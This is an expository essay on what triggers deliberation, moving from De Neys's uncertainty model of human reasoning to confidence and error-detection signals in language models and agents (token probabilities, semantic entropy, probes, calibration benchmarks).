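A trigger can repair only the failure to notice. Suppose that a share *w* of first answers is wrong, a trigger catches a share *d* of those errors, and deliberation corrects a share *r* of the errors caught. Ignoring any right answers that deliberation spoils, the gain in accuracy is

*w* × *d* × *r*.

A better trigger raises *d* but doesn't change *r*. Meyer and Frederick's hint, for example, flags the tempting error every time, so *d* is close to 1. Using round numbers close to theirs, suppose 85 of 100 people are wrong at first and the hint leads 20 of them to the right answer. Then *r* is 20/85, or about 0.24. At that rate, a trigger that caught half the errors would fix 10 of them, and one that caught every error would still leave 65 people wrong. *r* may be even lower for an ordinary trigger, which calls for a second look without ruling out a particular answer,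 but it would probably be higher among participants who read carefully and had a reason to get the answer right.

Raising *r* takes a different kind of help. Someone who notices the problem but falls back on the first answer may need to write down both conditions and test each one. Someone who doesn't know how to test them needs to learn how or pass the question to someone who knows. Repeated attempts are not enough. *The non-effects of repeated exposure to the Cognitive Reflection Test* (Meyer, Zhou and Frederick, 2018) followed 14,053 people who took the three-question test up to 25 times. Their scores rose by an average of 0.024 questions per attempt, or about one more right answer for every 40 attempts, and the whole gain came from the minority who kept spending time on the problems.

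## How can a fast process tell that a slow one is needed?

If only deliberation can produce "5 cents", a person must begin to doubt "10 cents" without comparing the two answers. The switch problem, as psychologists call it, is to explain how people move from a fast answer to deliberation without assuming that deliberation has already begun. De Neys examines five traditional accounts of the switch and finds fault with each.

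A person's switch to deliberation is easy to explain in two situations. In the first, no answer comes to mind, as with the square root of 19,163, so the person has to work one out. In the second, outside information contradicts the first answer, as when someone who expects a new colleague named Sue to be a woman hears that Sue is a man. The switch is harder to explain when a plausible answer comes to mind and nobody says it is wrong.

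### Five accounts of the switch

The standard account of how System 2 is activated is circular. It holds that System 2 monitors System 1's output and intervenes when the two conflict, but System 2 can't detect a conflict until it has its own answer, so it would already have to be running.

A popular variant holds that light deliberation runs all the time and triggers full deliberation when it finds a conflict. De Neys objects that if light deliberation can produce the right answer, full deliberation is unnecessary and nearly everyone should solve the problem, and if it can't, it has nothing to compare with the first answer. This objection is weaker than it seems, because checking an answer can take less work than finding the right one. Anyone who tests "10 cents" against the question can see that it fails, even without knowing the right price. But something would still have to trigger that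 check unless people ran it on every answer, which the many who write "10 cents" evidently don't do.

Other theorists add a third system that compares the outputs of System 1 and System 2. This doesn't solve the problem, because the third system still needs an answer from System 2 before it can compare anything.

In a fourth account, both systems run in parallel on every problem. This needs no switch, but it saves no effort, because the mind does the slow work every time. The mind also has to wait for the slow answer to compare it with the fast one, or else give the fast answer unchecked.

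In the last account, people never switch to deliberation on their own. They deliberate only when nothing comes to mind or when something external prompts them to. De Neys accepts that this account is coherent. It fits the people who write "10 cents", but it can't explain those who find the right answer without a hint.

All five accounts assume that the fast process cannot produce the right answer to a problem like the bat and ball. De Neys calls this assumption *exclusivity*, and his solution is to drop it.

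### Competing answers as the trigger

In De Neys's model, the fast process can bring several answers to mind at once, each with a strength between 0 and 1. The right answer can be among them because practice makes rules automatic. For example, suppose a person wins a prize for drawing a red marble from one of two trays. The small tray holds 10 marbles, 1 of them red, and the large tray holds 100, 9 of them red. The small tray gives the better chance, 10% against 9%, but the large one is tempting because it has more red marbles. An adult who learned fractions at school may feel drawn to both trays without calculating.

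The trigger is how close the two strengths are. Write *I*₁ and *I*₂ for the strengths of the competing answers and *U* for the resulting uncertainty:

*U* = 1 − |*I*₁ − *I*₂|

Deliberation starts when *U* rises above a threshold *d*. The fast process has already produced both answers, so it can register their closeness without any help from deliberation. An earlier model by Pennycook, Fugelsang and Koehler also made conflict between fast responses the cause of deliberation. De Neys doesn't give a value for *d*, but 0.7 will serve as an illustration:

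| What comes to mind | Strengths | *U* | Deliberation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers of similar strength | 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.9 | Yes |
| One strong answer and one weak one | 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.4 | No |
| A single strong answer | 0.8 | 0.2 | No |
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | Yes |

The second case could describe someone who slightly doubts "10 cents" but writes it anyway. In the third case, no other answer competes with the first. The formula uses only the strengths of the answers, so *U* is 0.2 whether the first answer is right or wrong. If that answer is "10 cents", the person does not deliberate, and a stronger pull toward it would make *U* even lower.

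Thinking changes the strengths, and the person stops deliberating once the same quantity, *U*, falls below the threshold. Suppose someone has two answers with strengths 0.6 and 0.5, and looks for reasons to believe the first. If they find none and its strength falls to 0.5, *U* rises to 1 and they keep thinking. If they find some and its strength rises to 0.9, *U* falls to 0.6 and they stop, even if the reasons were bad. This is one way people could end up defending a wrong first answer.

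De Neys describes the formula as a probable oversimplification. For example, two faint answers at 0.1 each give the same *U* as two strong ones at 0.9 each, although the strong conflict seems more worth resolving. He suggests multiplying by both strengths:

*U* = (1 − |*I*₁ − *I*₂|) × *I*₁ × *I*₂

The faint pair then scores 0.01 and the strong pair 0.81. But this version fails in the other cases. If nothing comes to mind, both strengths are zero and so is *U*, so a completely unfamiliar problem would never trigger deliberation. Neither would a single weak answer. Nobody has yet measured the strengths well enough to choose between such formulas, so the model is better read as a claim about what kind of signal triggers deliberation than as a way to calculate that signal.

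### Do people detect the conflict?

If the model is right, people who give the tempting answer should sometimes show signs of having registered another one. Psychologists call this *conflict detection*. To look for it, they compare a problem that has a trap with a version that doesn't. In the marble problem, they can put 11 red marbles in the large tray instead of 9, so that the tempting choice is also the right one. If people fall for the trap but take longer or feel less sure than they do on the version without it, they have presumably noticed something.

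In *Conflict monitoring in dual process theories of thinking*, De Neys and Glumicic (2008) used problems like the one about the lawyers and engineers, in which a description fits the much smaller group. Franssens and De Neys recount that participants thought aloud while solving them and almost never mentioned the group sizes. Yet people took longer when the description and the group sizes pointed to different answers, even when they went with the description. From these delays and the results of memory tests, De Neys and Glumicic concluded that people almost always detect such conflicts.

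Longer response times can't show whether the fast process noticed the conflict, because the extra time may itself be deliberation. If the slow process noticed it, the paradox remains. Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, therefore tried to rule out deliberation before the first answer in four experiments with the two-response procedure, using tight deadlines and a second mental task. Some people still gave the right answer immediately and with high confidence, despite a tempting wrong one.

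De Neys reports that such results typically held even with shorter deadlines and heavier mental loads. In a later study, people whose first answer was right often struggled to explain it but could usually do so after deliberating, which suggests that they had not worked it out before answering. De Neys concedes that the evidence can't be conclusive, because no theory specifies how many seconds of thought count as deliberation, so a critic can always argue that the deadline was too long. Some studies have also found no sign of conflict detection.

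Another approach is to ask people to ignore the rule and see whether it still affects them. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Logical Intuition in Base-Rate Problems Using the Instructional Manipulation Paradigm*, gave 45 people problems like this: a study contains 995 IT engineers and 5 boxers, and participant A is strong. How likely is A to be a boxer? People had to judge by the group sizes on some trials, and on others to ignore the sizes and judge by their beliefs about boxers and engineers. The researchers scored each estimate out of 100 for how well it followed the instruction.

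| Average over both instructions | Cues agree | Cues conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 82.7 | 61.2 |
| Response time | 6.1 s | 7.6 s |
| Confidence | 5.54 | 5.27 |

The effect of conflict did not differ significantly between the two instructions, so the group sizes seem to have influenced people who were trying to ignore them. With less extreme groups of about 700 and 300, the average score of 41 other people fell from 67.1 to 57.3. Zhu and colleagues conclude that people process group sizes intuitively. However, participants had no deadline. In the first experiment, they saw the group sizes for two seconds and then took at least six more on average, which is enough time for some deliberation. The experiments are therefore better evidence that group sizes are hard to ignore than that a fast process handles them.

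### Logic or surface cues?

Even if people register a conflict quickly, the competing answer need not come from any grasp of logic. In the argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore, roses are flowers," the conclusion is true but does not follow, since many things that need water are not flowers. Researchers usually class this as a conflict problem because the argument is invalid but its conclusion is believable. But if the argument *feels* valid to someone, that feeling agrees with their belief in the conclusion, and there is no conflict to detect. They would instead feel a conflict with "All flowers need water; humans need water; therefore, humans are flowers," which has the same form but a false conclusion. Researchers class that argument as free of conflict because it is both invalid and unbelievable.

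In *Conflict detection with invalid inferences*, Kosourikhina and Handley (2025) tested this idea on 94 students, who judged 64 arguments and rated their confidence in each judgment from 0 to 100. The table shows their average confidence for each kind of argument, along with the researchers' usual label for it.

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 76 (no conflict) | 69 (conflict) |
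| Invalid argument | 72 (conflict) | 66 (no conflict) |

Conflict lowered people's confidence in their answers when the arguments were valid, as the theory of logical intuition predicts. But when the arguments were invalid, people were more confident in their answers to the supposed conflict problems than to the no-conflict ones.

To test how valid the arguments seemed without help from belief, Kosourikhina and Handley replaced the key terms with nonsense words and allowed seven seconds for each argument. Students accepted 73% of the valid arguments and 66% of the invalid ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a second experiment with 151 people, the figures were 63% and 62%, and the backward effect appeared again. When the researchers reclassified the invalid arguments as ones that feel valid, the backward effect disappeared. They suspect that people use a matching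 heuristic, accepting a conclusion if it repeats the terms of the premises without adding or dropping a "not".

A simpler explanation is that odd conclusions make people unsure, since confidence was lower for unbelievable conclusions in both rows of the table. But another result favors the explanation that two cues compete. Students were about 13 points less confident when they rejected a believable conclusion than when they accepted one, but about equally confident either way when the conclusion was unbelievable. We would expect this if every argument feels valid. Rejecting "roses are flowers" would then go against both believability and apparent validity, while accepting or rejecting "humans are flowers" would go against only one of them.

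Kosourikhina and Handley subtitle their paper "All heuristics, no logic", which is too strong for experiments on a few forms of argument. As they recognize, their results leave the formula for *U* intact, because it needs only two competing answers, whatever their source. But the results weaken the link between conflict and error. With "roses are flowers", the repeated terms and the true conclusion both favor accepting the argument, so *U* is low even though the answer is wrong. Handley and two colleagues had raised a similar challenge in an earlier commentary. De Neys replied that years of practice should make fast answers overlap at least partly with real reasoning, but agreed that only experiments can show how much.

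### Objections to the model

The bat-and-ball problem is hard for the model to explain. Adults may have an automatic sense of proportions, but hardly anyone can automatically solve a price puzzle with new numbers. If "5 cents" doesn't come to mind, it can't compete with "10 cents". The model could still work if the fast process produces a vaguer rival, such as "it's not 10 cents" or "this needs algebra". People could learn that suspicion from earlier trick questions even if they can't solve the new one at a glance.

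Psychologists who study how people monitor their own thinking objected that they already had a better theory. In *Not feeling right about uncertainty monitoring*, Newman and Thompson (2023) pointed out that Thompson's feeling of rightness does the same job as *U*, can respond to conflict among other cues, and does not assume that right answers require deliberation. De Neys replied that a weak feeling of rightness does not explain the switch to deliberation unless we also know what weakened it. He argued that if nothing outside the person signals an error, the cause must be a competing fast answer. That does not seem to follow, since the experiments on fluency suggest that an answer can feel less right simply because it came to mind slowly, even with no rival present. Such a cue is still less informative than a rival answer, because it doesn't indicate what might be wrong.

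Newman and Thompson also argue that the model doesn't account for feeling sure that something is *wrong*. People who don't know the capital of Botswana can still be certain that it isn't Edinburgh. A firefighter may suddenly feel that something is amiss and that everyone must leave the building. De Neys would represent such a feeling as an answer of very low strength, which produces a high *U* and sets off deliberation. That works for someone who rejects Edinburgh and then tries to recall the right city, but not for the firefighter, who leaves at once. De Neys said he would revise the model if experiments showed that different feelings lead to different amounts of deliberation.

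Ackerman and Morsanyi (2023), in *We know what stops you from thinking forever*, object that the model leaves out much of what affects the decision to think, including instructions, time pressure, ability and anxiety. They also note that, under the model, a person whose uncertainty never falls would never stop thinking. For example, if two answers are stuck at 0.6 and 0.5, *U* stays at 0.9.

De Neys accepted most of this. He had set out to explain how people switch without outside help, but he agreed that outside influences need a place in the model, perhaps by changing the threshold. To explain when people stop deliberating, he suggested borrowing Ackerman's diminishing criterion, the idea that people accept less certainty as time passes. In his formula, *d* would rise during deliberation. If it started at 0.7 and rose by 0.01 per second, the person stuck at 0.9 would stop after 20 seconds.

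Melnikoff and Bargh, who reject dual-process theory altogether, suggested that people may learn from experience which kinds of problem benefit from extra thought, and use that to decide how hard to think. Someone who has often fallen for trick questions might slow down at any short puzzle about prices, however right the first answer feels. This trigger doesn't need a competing answer, so it could catch a strong wrong answer that *U* misses, but only if the problem looks like earlier ones where thinking helped. The two ideas are compatible, and De Neys allows that this kind of learning could help the fast process weigh the effort of deliberating.

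### What carries over to machines

The same paradox applies to an AI system that deliberates only some of the time. To save any work, its trigger has to use information available before deliberation starts, either from the request itself or from whatever the system computes while producing the fast answer. A trigger that depends on conflict can respond only to alternatives that the fast pass represents in some form.

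The closest machine counterpart to *U* comes from a classifier, which assigns a probability to each category on a list. The *margin* is the difference between the highest probability, *p*₁, and the second highest, *p*₂. The classifier's uncertainty can then be measured as 1 − (*p*₁ − *p*₂), which has the same form as De Neys's formula. A classifier that gives "dog" 0.55 and "wolf" 0.45 has a margin of 0.1 and an uncertainty of 0.9. If the probabilities were 0.95 and 0.05, the uncertainty would be 0.1.

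Unlike the strengths in De Neys's model, a classifier's probabilities have to add up to 1, which can hide how weak the evidence is. Suppose the evidence for "dog" has a strength of 0.2 and the evidence for "wolf" a strength of 0.02. By De Neys's formula, *U* is 0.82, so the case goes to deliberation. Dividing each strength by their total, 0.22, gives probabilities of 0.91 for "dog" and 0.09 for "wolf", and the uncertainty falls to 0.18. The classifier looks confident only because the evidence for "wolf" is even weaker than the evidence for "dog". Real classifiers use a different calculation to convert scores into probabilities, but it also discards the overall level of the scores.

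The comparison is even looser for a language model, because its probabilities apply to the next token and not to whole answers. Two tokens may have similar probabilities because they begin different answers, or because they begin different wordings of the same answer.

*U* and the margin can both miss an input that belongs to none of the classifier's categories. If a classifier trained only on dogs and wolves receives a picture of a fox, it may give "dog" a probability of 0.95. The margin is then large and nothing triggers a second look, because the classifier has no "fox" category to assign probability to.

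## What signals does a model have about its own fast answer?

A language model's fast answer comes with several numbers that could trigger deliberation, some of which require no extra computation. A signal's timing matters as well as its accuracy. If the signal is available before the answer, the system can send a hard question straight to deliberation. Waiting for the finished answer, or for ten versions of it, delays every case, including those where the fast answer was fine.

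### Token probabilities

To choose each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The simplest signal is the probability of the tokens it actually produced. For an answer of *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the usual summary is *perplexity*:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token a probability of 1. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 has a perplexity of 1.67. Averaging over the tokens keeps long answers from looking doubtful just because they are long.

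*Entropy* uses all the probabilities at one position, including those of the tokens the model didn't choose:

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

The entropy of the next-token distribution is 0 if one token has all the probability and 0.69 nats if two tokens have 0.5 each. Entropy at the first token of the answer is available before the model has written anything.

The model computes these probabilities anyway, so using them takes almost no extra compute, but not everyone can see them. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 returned the probability of only one candidate per token, which isn't enough to compute the entropy.

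Token probability is the closest thing a model has to fluency in people, which is the ease with which an answer comes to mind. Both are by-products of producing an answer and reflect how readily it follows from the question. Fluent answers also come faster in people, but a standard language model does about the same amount of computation for every token. An unlikely token therefore takes as long to produce as a likely one, and the model's ease in answering shows up only in the probabilities.

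The two also mislead in similar ways. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that fluent false statements can remain highly probable when they follow common linguistic or factual patterns. Similarly, "10 cents" comes easily to people even though it is wrong.

### Repeated samples and semantic entropy

A model usually picks its tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. If the answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong. Manakul and colleagues used this idea in 2023 to build SelfCheckGPT, a detector that checks whether extra samples support or contradict the main answer. The method needs only the text, so it works with any chatbot. Ten samples take roughly ten times the computation of one, though a system can generate them in parallel to save time.

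Counting disagreements is harder than it sounds, because two answers can differ in wording and agree in meaning. *Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues developed in a 2024 paper in *Nature*, groups the samples by meaning first:

1. Draw *N* answers to the same question.
2. Put answers that mean the same thing into one group.
3. Treat each group's share of the answers as its probability, *p*ₖ.
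4. Compute the entropy over the groups: −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ.

The second step needs another model. *HalluScan* (2026) uses a model that predicts whether one text implies another, and groups two answers if each implies the other. Pawar and colleagues instead convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and group answers whose lists are similar enough.

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times. Seven answers say Canberra in different words, two say Sydney and one says Melbourne. The semantic entropy is

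−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80.

If we treated all ten wordings as different answers, each would have a probability of 0.1 and the entropy would be ln 10, or 2.30, the highest possible value for ten samples. It would also be 2.30 if all ten answers were Canberra in different words, although the semantic entropy would be 0. We therefore can't use entropy over wordings to tell whether a model is sure of the answer or guessing.

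Semantic entropy can miss errors because it measures only how much the answers vary. It would still be 0.80 if seven answers had been Sydney and two Canberra, and it would be 0 if all ten had been Sydney.

This happens often. Pawar and colleagues tested standard semantic entropy on GPT-5.4 with seven datasets, and its AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.62, close to chance. Depending on the dataset, all samples fell into one group for 39% to 99% of the questions that produced a false answer. The 99% came from summaries of financial texts, and the grouping method may partly explain it, because a paragraph with one wrong figure looks much like the correct paragraph. A version that measures degrees of similarity instead of forming groups did much better on that dataset, with an AUROC of 0.75.

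Token probabilities can help when the samples agree. A measure that combines the average token uncertainty across all samples with how much confidence varies between them scored 0.81 on reading handwritten checks, where standard semantic entropy scored exactly 0.50. On the financial summaries, the combined measure scored only 0.56.

### Asking the model about its answer

The most obvious way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it, as a number or in words such as "almost certain". This uses a few extra tokens and needs no special access. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) report that the stated confidence of Google's Gemma 3 27B had an AUROC of 0.71 on trivia questions. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens did slightly better, at 0.75.

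A model's stated confidence depends on how it is asked. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it answered in words, but in 80% when it had to give a number. Stated confidence can also differ from the confidence implied by token probabilities. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that it averaged 25 to 60 percentage points higher on difficult ten-choice questions.

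In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues introduced another method, in which the model reads its own answer and labels it true or false. The signal is the probability of the token "True", often written P(True). This probability is more informative than the word itself, because a model might write "True" whether the probability is 0.55 or 0.99. Computing P(True) requires one more short pass through the model and access to its token probabilities.

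Both methods ask a model to judge its own work, which seems to inflate its confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that confidence in the same answers was consistently higher when the prompt presented them as the model's own than when it presented them as the user's. For one cluster of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when they were presented as the user's but as high as 60% when they were presented as the model's. A system might therefore get a more useful signal by presenting the fast answer to the model as someone else's.

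### Reading the model's activations

*Activations* are the numbers that a model computes internally on the way to its next token. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input and estimates whether the answer will be right. In the simplest kind, if *h* is the list of activations at some position, the estimate is

P(right) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where *w* gives a weight to each activation, *b* is a constant and σ squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1. To find the weights, researchers run the model on many questions, mark its answers, and fit the probe to the results. Azaria and Mitchell trained an early probe of this kind, SAPLMA, in 2023. Once it is trained, a probe adds almost nothing to the cost of an answer, but it requires access to the model's internals and a supply of marked answers.

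A probe can read the activations at the last token of the question, before the fast answer begins. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), such a probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.881 whether a model's first attempt at a program would pass its tests, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, compared probes with a stronger baseline, a classifier that sees only which words the question contains:

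| Model and task | Probe | Words in the question | Question length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, programming | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, programming | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

The programming probe has the highest score, but the words of the question predict failure nearly as well. The mathematics result is better evidence that activations contain information about failure beyond what the question's words provide.

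Probes got worse at predicting success in advance as models reasoned for longer. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B on mathematics, the AUROC was 0.78 at low reasoning effort and 0.64 at high effort, although a more complex probe reached 0.76 at high effort. The success of deliberation therefore seems harder to predict than the success of a fast answer, which matters for deciding when to escalate.

A probe can also read the activations while the model is working. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested one 48 tokens into the reasoning, on cases where the model had not yet stated an answer, and the probe scored 0.758. The test included only 45 wrong answers, so the figure is rough.

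Activations may add little to the other signals. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built a detector from the text of the question and answer, token scores, agreement among samples and stated confidence, then added a probe of the model's activations. They tested two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on cybersecurity questions. The probe raised the AUROC by about 0.004 when the model had to recall an identifier and 0.039 when it chose from a list. The recall task left little room for improvement, since for one model the identifier it wrote was enough to reach 0.98. A probe that doesn't improve detection could still be useful if it replaces repeated sampling with one small calculation.

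### Asking a different model

Disagreement from a second model is another reason to doubt a fast answer. The simplest test is to send both models the same question and compare their answers, which requires generating a second answer. A version that takes less compute feeds the first model's answer to the second model and measures the probability the second assigns to each token, so the second model doesn't have to generate any text. This also works when the first model's own probabilities aren't available.

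*Proxy Confidence* (2026) applied this to agents, models that act through tools such as search engines or databases. A second model with 32 billion parameters gave an overall verdict on each tool call and the probabilities of the call's tokens. On tasks with a missing parameter, these two signals were weak separately, with AUROCs of 0.52 and 0.57, but a learned combination reached 0.70. They were nearly unrelated, so they tended to catch different errors.

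One model can usefully check another's answers. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers were correct. Qwen predicted the correctness of Llama's answers better than Llama did.

However, different models often fail on the same questions. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found in *Masked by Consensus* that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. When both models are wrong, comparing their answers reveals the error only if the answers differ.

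### How the signals compare

Results from separate papers are hard to compare because the models and questions differ. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 detectors on the same answers from four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, across 17 datasets. The table shows six of the detectors, and its question-answering column averages the four models' scores.

| Signal | Available | Extra cost | AUROC, question answering | Best AUROC on any task |
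|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | As the answer is written | Almost none | 0.70 | 0.83 (tool calls, Llama-3.1-8B) |
| Agreement among samples (SelfCheckGPT) | After | Five more answers and a comparison | 0.67 | 0.81 (mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B) |
| Semantic entropy | After | Five samples and grouping | 0.62 | 0.76 (multilingual reading, Llama-3.2-3B) |
| Stated confidence | After | A few tokens | 0.64 | 0.69 (tool calls, Qwen3-8B) |
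| P(True) | After | One short pass | 0.73 | 0.82 (mathematics, Qwen3-14B) |
| Probe (SAPLMA) | After, in this test | Training, then almost none | 0.78 | 0.93 (tool calls, Llama-3.1-8B) |

Perplexity, which takes almost no extra compute, beat both of the more compute-intensive sampling methods on question answering. But a simple count of shared wording among samples reached 0.82 on mathematics with Qwen3-14B, so sampling can be worth the extra compute on some tasks.

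Each signal's performance also varies more than its best score suggests. P(True) reached 0.82 on mathematics with one model but fell to 0.50 on multilingual reading with another. The probe also had an advantage because it was trained on marked answers from the same dataset it was tested on, while the other five signals needed no training. The weakest scores may be too high. None of the hundreds of results is below 0.5, although some useless detectors should fall below it by chance, so the benchmark may have reversed the scores that pointed the wrong way.

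### Self-knowledge or the wording of the question?

A signal can predict errors without containing any information about the model's own state. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) gives two examples. If a model is good at science and bad at history, a probe can predict its errors by recognizing history questions. The probe can also learn that questions with two options are easier to get right than open-ended ones. These shortcuts work on a familiar test but fail when the questions change.

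Ashuach and colleagues tested whether a model's activations contain private information about its own errors. If they do, a probe on those activations should predict the errors better than a probe on any other model's. Over all questions, the researchers found no consistent advantage. They then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, where the other model's success is no guide to the first's. On these, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics. A model's activations may reflect whether it has retrieved a particular fact, but there is no sign that they contain private information about whether it will solve a mathematics problem.

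The best evidence on stated confidence comes from experiments that change a model's activations but not the text. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B computes a confidence signal at the line break right after its answer, before it is asked for a rating. When they copied the activations at that point from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, and the reverse swap raised it. Since the text stayed the same, the wording of the question and answer can't explain the change.

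The researchers also blocked the model from attending to parts of the text when it gave its rating. Blocking the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant token. Blocking the line break changed about 21%. So the model seems to retrieve a stored judgment rather than make a new one when asked for a rating.

The model's stated confidence reflects more than the fluency of its answer. Token probabilities explained only 10% of the variation in that confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. But those activations could partly reflect how hard the question looks, since the model has read the question by then.

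An internal signal can also be wrong. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, replaced confident wrong answers from two 3-billion-parameter models with the correct ones. In some cases, the models were much less confident in the correct answers. The researchers traced the inflated confidence in these cases to a small set of internal components. Cutting the connections among those components removed about three-quarters of the models' preference for high confidence ratings over low ones.

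Models appear to act on these signals. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured four models' confidence on multiple-choice questions and then let them skip questions. Low confidence predicted which questions the models would skip, even after the researchers controlled for difficulty and content. They estimated difficulty from a single model, GPT-4o, so this control may miss some difficulty specific to each model. But Gemma 3 27B skipped fewer questions when they artificially raised its internal confidence signal, and more when they lowered it. Stated confidence helped predict skipping beyond what token probabilities could, although it was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

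### Signs of trouble in an agent's progress

An agent working on a long task gets something that a chatbot answering a single question lacks, which is feedback from its surroundings. A program can read the following signals from the agent's log as it works, at very little cost:

- **Failed actions.** *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (2026) divides the number of tool calls that return an error by the total number of tool calls.
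- **Repetition.** The same paper reduces each action to a standard form and looks for repeats, including an agent that alternates between two actions.
- **Lack of progress.** Here the program counts steps that bring no new source or evidence. *Sentry* (2026) adds agents that keep planning without acting, and agents that go on gathering information after they have enough.
- **Unfamiliar surroundings.** A program can check whether what comes back resembles what the agent asked for. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) measured the overlap in wording between the question, the search query and the result. Together with other simple features of the first tool call, this helped predict which runs would later fail.

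Suppose an agent has to change a setting and keeps trying to open a file that doesn't exist. After ten tool calls, six have returned errors, five of them from the same call. The model may still give the next identical call a probability of 0.95, because token probability measures how well a step fits the preceding text, and that text is full of the same call. The error messages come from the file system, so they don't depend on the model's judgment.

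Confidence seems to be a poor guide in the middle of long tasks. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tracked several uncertainty signals through research tasks with five models. Halfway through, none had an average AUROC above 0.60, and they became much more informative only as the agent finished. By then it may be too late, since agents can make irreversible mistakes early on, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out.

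The evidence that progress signals, such as repetition and stagnation, do better is promising but incomplete. *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) found that token probability and stated confidence were not enough to identify failed runs. At the most suspicious step of each failed run, the average score was 0.981 for repetition and 0.883 for stagnation. But the researchers chose those steps because they looked anomalous, and the averages cover only failed runs. Successful agents also repeat themselves, such as when retrying a busy server.

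A predictor of agent failure may also score well because it detects hard tasks, not because it detects runs that are going badly. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports a predictor that scored 0.841 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, using only fixed properties of each task, before the agent had done anything. It did about as well as some systems that watch the agent closely. Knowing that a task is hard is enough to choose a stronger model at the start, but to decide whether to interrupt a run, a system needs to know whether this attempt is going worse than others at the same task.

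Similar signals exist within a single stretch of reasoning. *HRBench* tests words such as "wait" and "hmm" as triggers. In *SOMA* (Qian, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a small, fast model reads the reasoning about every 256 tokens and estimates the probability that it shows a described problem, such as rechecking a settled answer without a specific concern. The paper likens this monitor to the feeling of rightness in people, but the monitor judges only the visible text, so it would not detect a problem in reasoning that moves steadily toward a wrong answer without repetition or hesitation.

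## How well does a model's confidence track its errors?

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that large pretrained language models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Developers then turn such models into assistants through post-training, and OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that this made GPT-4's calibration worse. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that this may happen because the people who rate answers during training prefer confident ones. The 2022 and 2023 results are based on the probabilities a model assigns to answer options. Many companies no longer reveal these, so most recent studies measure the confidence a model states.

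### Stated confidence in recent models

In July 2026, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, reported results for 15 models on 200 unpublished four-choice questions. A quarter of the questions ask for facts the model could not have known, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The rest are spatial puzzles, multi-step calculations and questions about the exact wording of well-known texts. The main measure is the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome:

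Brier = (1/*N*) × Σ (*q* − *y*)²

where *q* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Zero is perfect. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% scores 0.1875 on average.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 77% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
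| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% | 0.145 | 0.096 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 0.213 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.367 | 0.344 |
| One human volunteer | 71% | 0.105 | 0.053 |

Five of the 15 models had worse Brier scores than random guessing, which scores 0.1875. *ConfidenceBench* concludes that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated, but the top two Brier scores differ by less than they vary between runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are better evidence that accuracy doesn't determine calibration, since they were equally accurate but one had twice the calibration error of the other. The benchmark doesn't report AUROC, so it can't show which model's confidence would be the best trigger for deliberation.

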